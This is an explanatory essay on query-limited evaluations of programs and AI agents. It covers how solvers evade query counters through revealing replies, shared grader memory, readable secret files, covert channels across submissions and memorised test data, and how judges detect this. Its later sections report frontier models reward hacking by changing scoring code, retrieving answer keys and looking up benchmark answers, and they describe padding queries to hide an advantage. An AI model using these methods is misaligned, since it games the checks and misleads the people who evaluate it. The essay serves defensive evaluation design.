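ARC-AGI-3 counts an agent's actions instead of its questions. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines an action as a move that affects the game, so the agent's reasoning and tool use don't count.

The score compares the agent's number of actions on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the ratio is squared, so an agent that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 earns a quarter of the marks for that level. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels carry more weight. As in FrontierCS, the penalty grows gradually, with no single cut-off between passing and failing.

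The ARC Prize Foundation wanted this measure to penalise brute force, meaning trying many moves blindly. It also ran random players for up to a million steps to check that they couldn't get past the introductory levels. But the measure penalises brute force only inside the game. Once an agent has worked out the rules, it can write its own copy of the game, try millions of move sequences there, and play only the shortest one that works. Similarly, a program that has read a whole graph can search for the largest clique without making any more queries.

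According to the ARC Prize Foundation, frontier AI systems scored below 1% on this measure in March 2026, although its human testers could solve every game.

### A cap on questions and a cap on queries

A cap on an agent's questions limits what it can learn before it submits a program, while a cap on the program's queries limits what the program can do each time it runs. Suppose the hidden function in CodeARC sorts a list. Even if the agent were allowed only one question, it might recognise this from seeing [3, 1, 2] become [1, 2, 3], and submit bubble sort. The testing tool would find no difference between the program's outputs and the hidden function's. If the program instead had to sort a shuffled list of a thousand items through an interface that allowed only 20,000 comparisons, bubble sort would fail however many questions the agent had asked beforehand.

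Only the cap on the program's queries restricts which algorithm the submitted program can use. The cap on the agent's questions can even encourage substitution, because an agent that knows little about the hidden function has reason to submit the simplest program that fits.

The distinction disappears when the agent solves the task directly and submits no program. If the agent itself queries range sums to find the *k*-th zero, a limit of 20 queries rules out scanning a long row cell by cell, just as it would for a program. But the agent answers for only one row. It might use another method on the next row, and it leaves no program that anyone could prove correct for every row.

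An evaluation can limit both attempts and queries. In the revision test on InteractBench, the model had five attempts to write a program, and each program had a query budget. Extra attempts gave the model more chances to find a suitable algorithm, but its final program still had to stay within the query budget.

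## How can information reach the solver without being counted?

A query budget works only if everything the solver learns about the hidden data comes from counted queries. A *side channel* is any route by which such information reaches the solver uncounted. It may be a flaw in the judge's software or an ordinary feature, such as an error message or the report a contestant receives after each submission.

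### What a leaked bit is worth

If each query has *r* possible replies, a solver with *B* queries can distinguish at most *r* to the power of *B* inputs. Each leaked bit can double that number. If *N* inputs all need different answers and the side channel carries *L* bits, then

$$r^{B}\cdot 2^{L} \ge N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B \ge \frac{\log_2 N - L}{\log_2 r}.$$

Sorting a thousand items takes 8,530 bits of information, so a leak of 1,000 bits would lower the leaf-counting bound from 8,530 comparisons to 7,530. Leaking one extra bit with every reply would lower the bound further, because the leak then grows with the number of queries. Each reply would have four possible forms instead of two, which halves the bound to 4,265.

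When the answer is short, a few leaked bits can replace a much larger number of queries. Finding the smallest of a thousand items takes 999 comparisons, but ten bits are enough to identify the item, so a solver that receives them needs no comparisons.

### Replies that reveal too much

In C, a comparison function may return any negative number for "smaller" and any positive number for "larger", and programmers often write one by subtracting one item from the other. An interactor that passed this difference on would reveal how far apart the items are. A solver could then compare the first item with each of the other 999, work out the order of the whole list, and run bubble sort on its own copy. Merge sort makes more than 999 comparisons on every list of this length, so any budget that allows merge sort would also allow this program.

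Error messages can reveal even more. Suppose a solver has to follow a chain of random 64-bit labels, each written as 16 hexadecimal digits. Guessing a whole label could take up to 2^64 queries. But if the interactor rejects a wrong label with a message that identifies the first wrong digit, the solver can find the digits one at a time, with at most 16 attempts per digit and 256 queries per label.

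The defence is to allow only a few possible replies and to treat all failed queries alike, for example by returning a random string for any wrong label. The drawback is that honest programmers get no hint of what went wrong when their program has a small bug.

The time an interactor takes to reply can also reveal information. If it compares two names letter by letter, it takes longer when they begin with the same letters. The interactor could delay every reply until the slowest comparison would have finished, but at a millisecond each, 20,000 comparisons would then take 20 seconds. For sorting, replacing the items with their ranks before the run is faster, because each comparison then involves two small numbers. An adaptive interactor can't do this because it doesn't fix the ranks in advance.

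### Memory that the judge and the solver share

*Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) uses a guessing game to explain the risk of compiling the solver and the grader into one program, as the IOI does. The grader holds a secret number from 0 to a million. The solver may ask up to 20 questions of the form "is it less than *x*?", the fewest that always suffice. The solver's code can access the memory that holds the secret and the query counter, so a malicious solver could read the number directly or interfere with the counter so that some queries go unrecorded.

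Past IOI graders had disguised variable names and input files, and marked their output with a secret string. According to Mareš, some contestants still cheated. He calls shared memory "a very poor security boundary" and argues that no disguise can make it secure. He recommends running the grader as a separate process outside the *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which the judge runs a contestant's program.

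Separate processes make each query slower. If a message and its reply take ten microseconds, 20,000 comparisons take only 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters. But Nikházy, Noszály and Deák (2021), in *Why You Should Know and Not Only Use Sorting Algorithms*, suggest a version of a matching task that allows up to 10 million queries, and that many would take 100 seconds. For such tasks, Mareš proposes a small block of shared memory that holds only the messages. The grader would copy each message before checking it, so that the solver couldn't change it afterwards. He thinks this design needs further investigation.

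A sandbox also has to hide files and information about other programs. Mareš reports that contest organisers have surprisingly often left secret inputs or correct outputs where a contestant's program could read them, usually by mistake. Newer sandboxes such as Isolate, which he helped to write, make only selected directories visible. The compiler needs the same restrictions, because anything it can read can end up in the contestant's program. The number of the current test should also stay hidden, because it identifies the solver's input and, in a set of 100 tests, provides nearly seven bits of information.

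### Objects the solver can examine for itself

A solver that holds the items themselves doesn't need the interface to compare them. In Python, a program that receives two numbers can compare them with an ordinary `<`, and the interactor can't count the comparison. Ordinary numbers cause the same problem in Lean, but an author can hide them behind an abstract type.

A judge can give the solver opaque labels instead of values and keep the table that links the labels to the items. The labels should be random, because if the input file is sorted, labels numbered in file order would reveal the ranking. The interactor also has to count the queries, since a solver that reports its own total can leave some out. With this design, the judge has to look up labels for every query, and solvers can't use algorithms that need the values, such as radix sort.

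### Hidden data that the solver can recognise

A solver can also contain the hidden data before the run starts. Suppose a judge always uses the same 100 shuffled lists of a thousand items. A solver that stores them all only has to identify which one it was given. With so many possible comparisons, one almost always splits the remaining candidates about evenly, so seven replies can be enough, because 2 to the power of 7 is 128. The stored orders take up about 107 kilobytes, or much less if the solver stores the generator and its seeds instead.

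Requiring a proof of correctness doesn't exclude such a program. Like the Lean program that sorts numbers privately, it can confirm the order with 999 comparisons and fall back on bubble sort if the check fails. It then sorts every list correctly but makes only 1,006 comparisons on the judge's. To exclude it, the author has to require a proof that the program stays within the budget on every list, or test it on new lists.

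InteractBench's fixed suites of 100 cases carry this risk. Li and colleagues include the hidden cases in each problem's package. They plan to release a new version every six months, but adding new problems doesn't protect the old problems' cases.

A judge can avoid the problem by drawing a new seed after receiving the program and recording it so others can repeat the run. The seed has to be long enough, because a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion different lists, and in principle about 32 comparisons could identify the right one. The solver would have to search through the seeds between queries, which would take about six hours at five microseconds per seed. A time limit would prevent this search, and a 128-bit seed with a cryptographic generator would make it infeasible.

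Fresh data make scores harder to compare, because two programs may face lists of different difficulty. They can also be weaker tests. Forišek (2006), in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, notes that test inputs often fail to expose every flawed program. Purely random data would omit the rare cases that an expert built to expose particular errors, so the task author has to write those cases into the generator. An adaptive interactor leaves no fixed data to memorise, but it can exclude good randomised algorithms such as quicksort.

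### Messages from one submission to the next

A contestant who may submit several programs can learn about the hidden data from the results. Forišek (2006), in *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, calls this a *covert channel*, a term from computer security for an unintended means of communication. A program can encode a message in how it ends and how much memory it uses. In his example, each submission transmits seven bits.

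Mareš estimates that a submission can reveal 13 bits per test through its reported memory use and running time. If the judge reports memory in megabytes up to 256, a program can choose one of 256 values, which gives eight bits. With a time limit of five seconds and steps of 100 milliseconds, the running time gives another five. The steps have to be that long because measured times vary by up to a few tens of milliseconds. According to IOI 2025's *Grading Environment*, the grading servers had several processor features turned off, including Turbo Boost. This usually makes timing steadier and therefore fairer, but it can also let the running time carry more information.

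At this rate, fifty submissions could reveal 650 bits about each test. That is far less than the 8,530 bits needed to specify an arbitrary order of a thousand items, but it is enough for tasks with short answers. Finding the *k*-th zero by repeatedly cutting the row into thirds takes 24 queries, four more than the contest allows. After 20 queries, the search has narrowed the row to one of 59,049 stretches, which takes 16 bits to report. Two submissions could report these bits, and a third could finish the search with four more queries. Each run would stay within the query limit, but the runs together would exceed it. A benchmark that lets a model revise its program after feedback on the same hidden data may allow the same method.

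To reduce the leak, Mareš suggests reporting only the highest time and memory use over all the tests, and how many tests ended in each verdict. With ten tests and four possible verdicts, this reduces the most that a submission can leak from about 150 bits to about 21. It also gives contestants less information for finding honest mistakes. Forišek thinks that some kinds of contest can't close this channel and can only make it less useful. He warns that contestants can use leaked data to write an incorrect program that still passes the tests, especially when every answer is yes or no.

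### AI agents that looked for the answers

Contest judges mainly deal with programs, but an AI agent may have a computer, internet access and hours to explore before it submits anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models under test had changed scoring code or found the answers METR used to check their work. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

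In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, described similar cases. Models had looked up benchmark answers online during tests by the company Scale AI, and blocking the site that hosted many of the answers lowered performance by about 15%. NIST also reported that agents tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, had found information about later versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

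Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists more recent cases:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on tasks from an early version of one benchmark.
- Anthropic documented two runs in which the same model recovered a benchmark's answer key, and 16 in which it tried and failed.
- In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, and it judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix.
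- Later that month METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had uncovered one task's hidden tests and, on another, code describing the expected answer.
- In July OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

These reports make it unsafe to assume that an agent will use only the interface it is offered, but they don't show how often an agent would bypass a query counter, since they concern other kinds of evaluations. Asking an agent not to cheat doesn't seem to help much. In a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model reward-hacked in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat."

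Forišek advised in 2006 that, ideally, most of the secret material should not be on the machine that runs the submission, and this applies well to these cases. An agent that can open an InteractBench package on its own machine doesn't need to query anything, so the interactor and the hidden data should be on another computer, even though replies to queries will be slower.

### Auditing the runs

By definition, each of a solver's queries depends only on the transcript so far. An auditor can therefore save the replies from a run and feed them to the solver again on a machine that doesn't hold the hidden data. Given the same random numbers, the solver must send the same queries and give the same answer. If the queries or answer differ, something other than the replies influenced one of the runs. The cause may be innocent, such as a program that takes its random seed from the clock, so the judge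 should supply the seed.

Replaying a run can't detect replies that reveal too much, because the solver receives the same replies again. For a comparison interface, the auditor can test for rank invariance instead, by replacing the hidden items with their ranks and checking that the transcript stays the same.

Data stored inside the program also survive a replay, but testing the program on new hidden data exposes them. *ISC procedures and policies* (Łącki, 2022) describes an IOI rule based on this idea. Contestants may extract some information about the test data, for example to find a bug, but may not use it to submit a program that would solve significantly fewer cases with equivalent data, such as data from a different random seed.

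Testing a program on new data can't expose a side channel that works on every input. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden extra tests only minimally improved the detection of reward hacking on ordinary coding tasks. They also found that a language model judging the solutions was highly effective at detecting it in clear cases.

The number of queries is evidence too. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* mentions abnormally high scores as one of METR's signs of cheating. In most evaluations somebody has to decide what counts as abnormal, but a query-counting interface allows a calculation. If the hidden input is equally likely to be any of *N* inputs that all need different answers, then for any solver without a side channel

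$$\Pr[\text{correct after at most } q \text{ queries}] \;\le\; \frac{r^{q}}{N}.$$

This is another leaf-counting argument, because the answer at each leaf is right for only one input. It also applies to randomized solvers. For shuffled lists of a thousand items, it gives these limits.

| Comparisons in a correct run | Highest possible chance without a leak |
|---|---|
| 8,529 | 76% |
| 8,520 | 1 in 675 |
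| 8,500 | 1 in 700 million |
| 1,006 | less than 1 in 10^2264 |

A single run just below the lower bound of 8,530 comparisons is therefore not suspicious, because that bound applies to the worst case. A run of 8,500 comparisons is suspicious, even if it is one of a hundred. Checking for such runs would immediately catch the program that recognises stored lists.

The calculation requires random data, because a legitimate program given an already sorted list of 1,000 items may compare each item with its neighbour and stop after 999 comparisons. For lists that the author has chosen, it is better to check the transcript for a certificate, meaning replies that prove the answer. A solver that gives the right order without a certificate has either guessed or received information that wasn't counted.

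Luck plays a larger part on other tasks. A solver that reads 1,000 cells in random order to find the only 1 will find it on the first read once in a thousand runs. The probability of this happening by luck five times in a hundred runs on fresh data is about one in 14 million, so a judge should look at many runs together. According to Łącki, the IOI's scientific committee doesn't consider a lucky randomised program sufficient reason to rejudge submissions. A benchmark, however, can run the program again.

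None of these counts will expose a solver that hides its advantage. A solver that already knows the order could make the 999 comparisons that a certificate needs, then add about 7,700 pointless ones to make its total look like merge sort's. A replay without the hidden data would still catch the solver if it got the order from shared memory or a file.

A solver flagged for using a leak may have been able to solve the problem without it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detector flagged 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. The correction lowered its score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.
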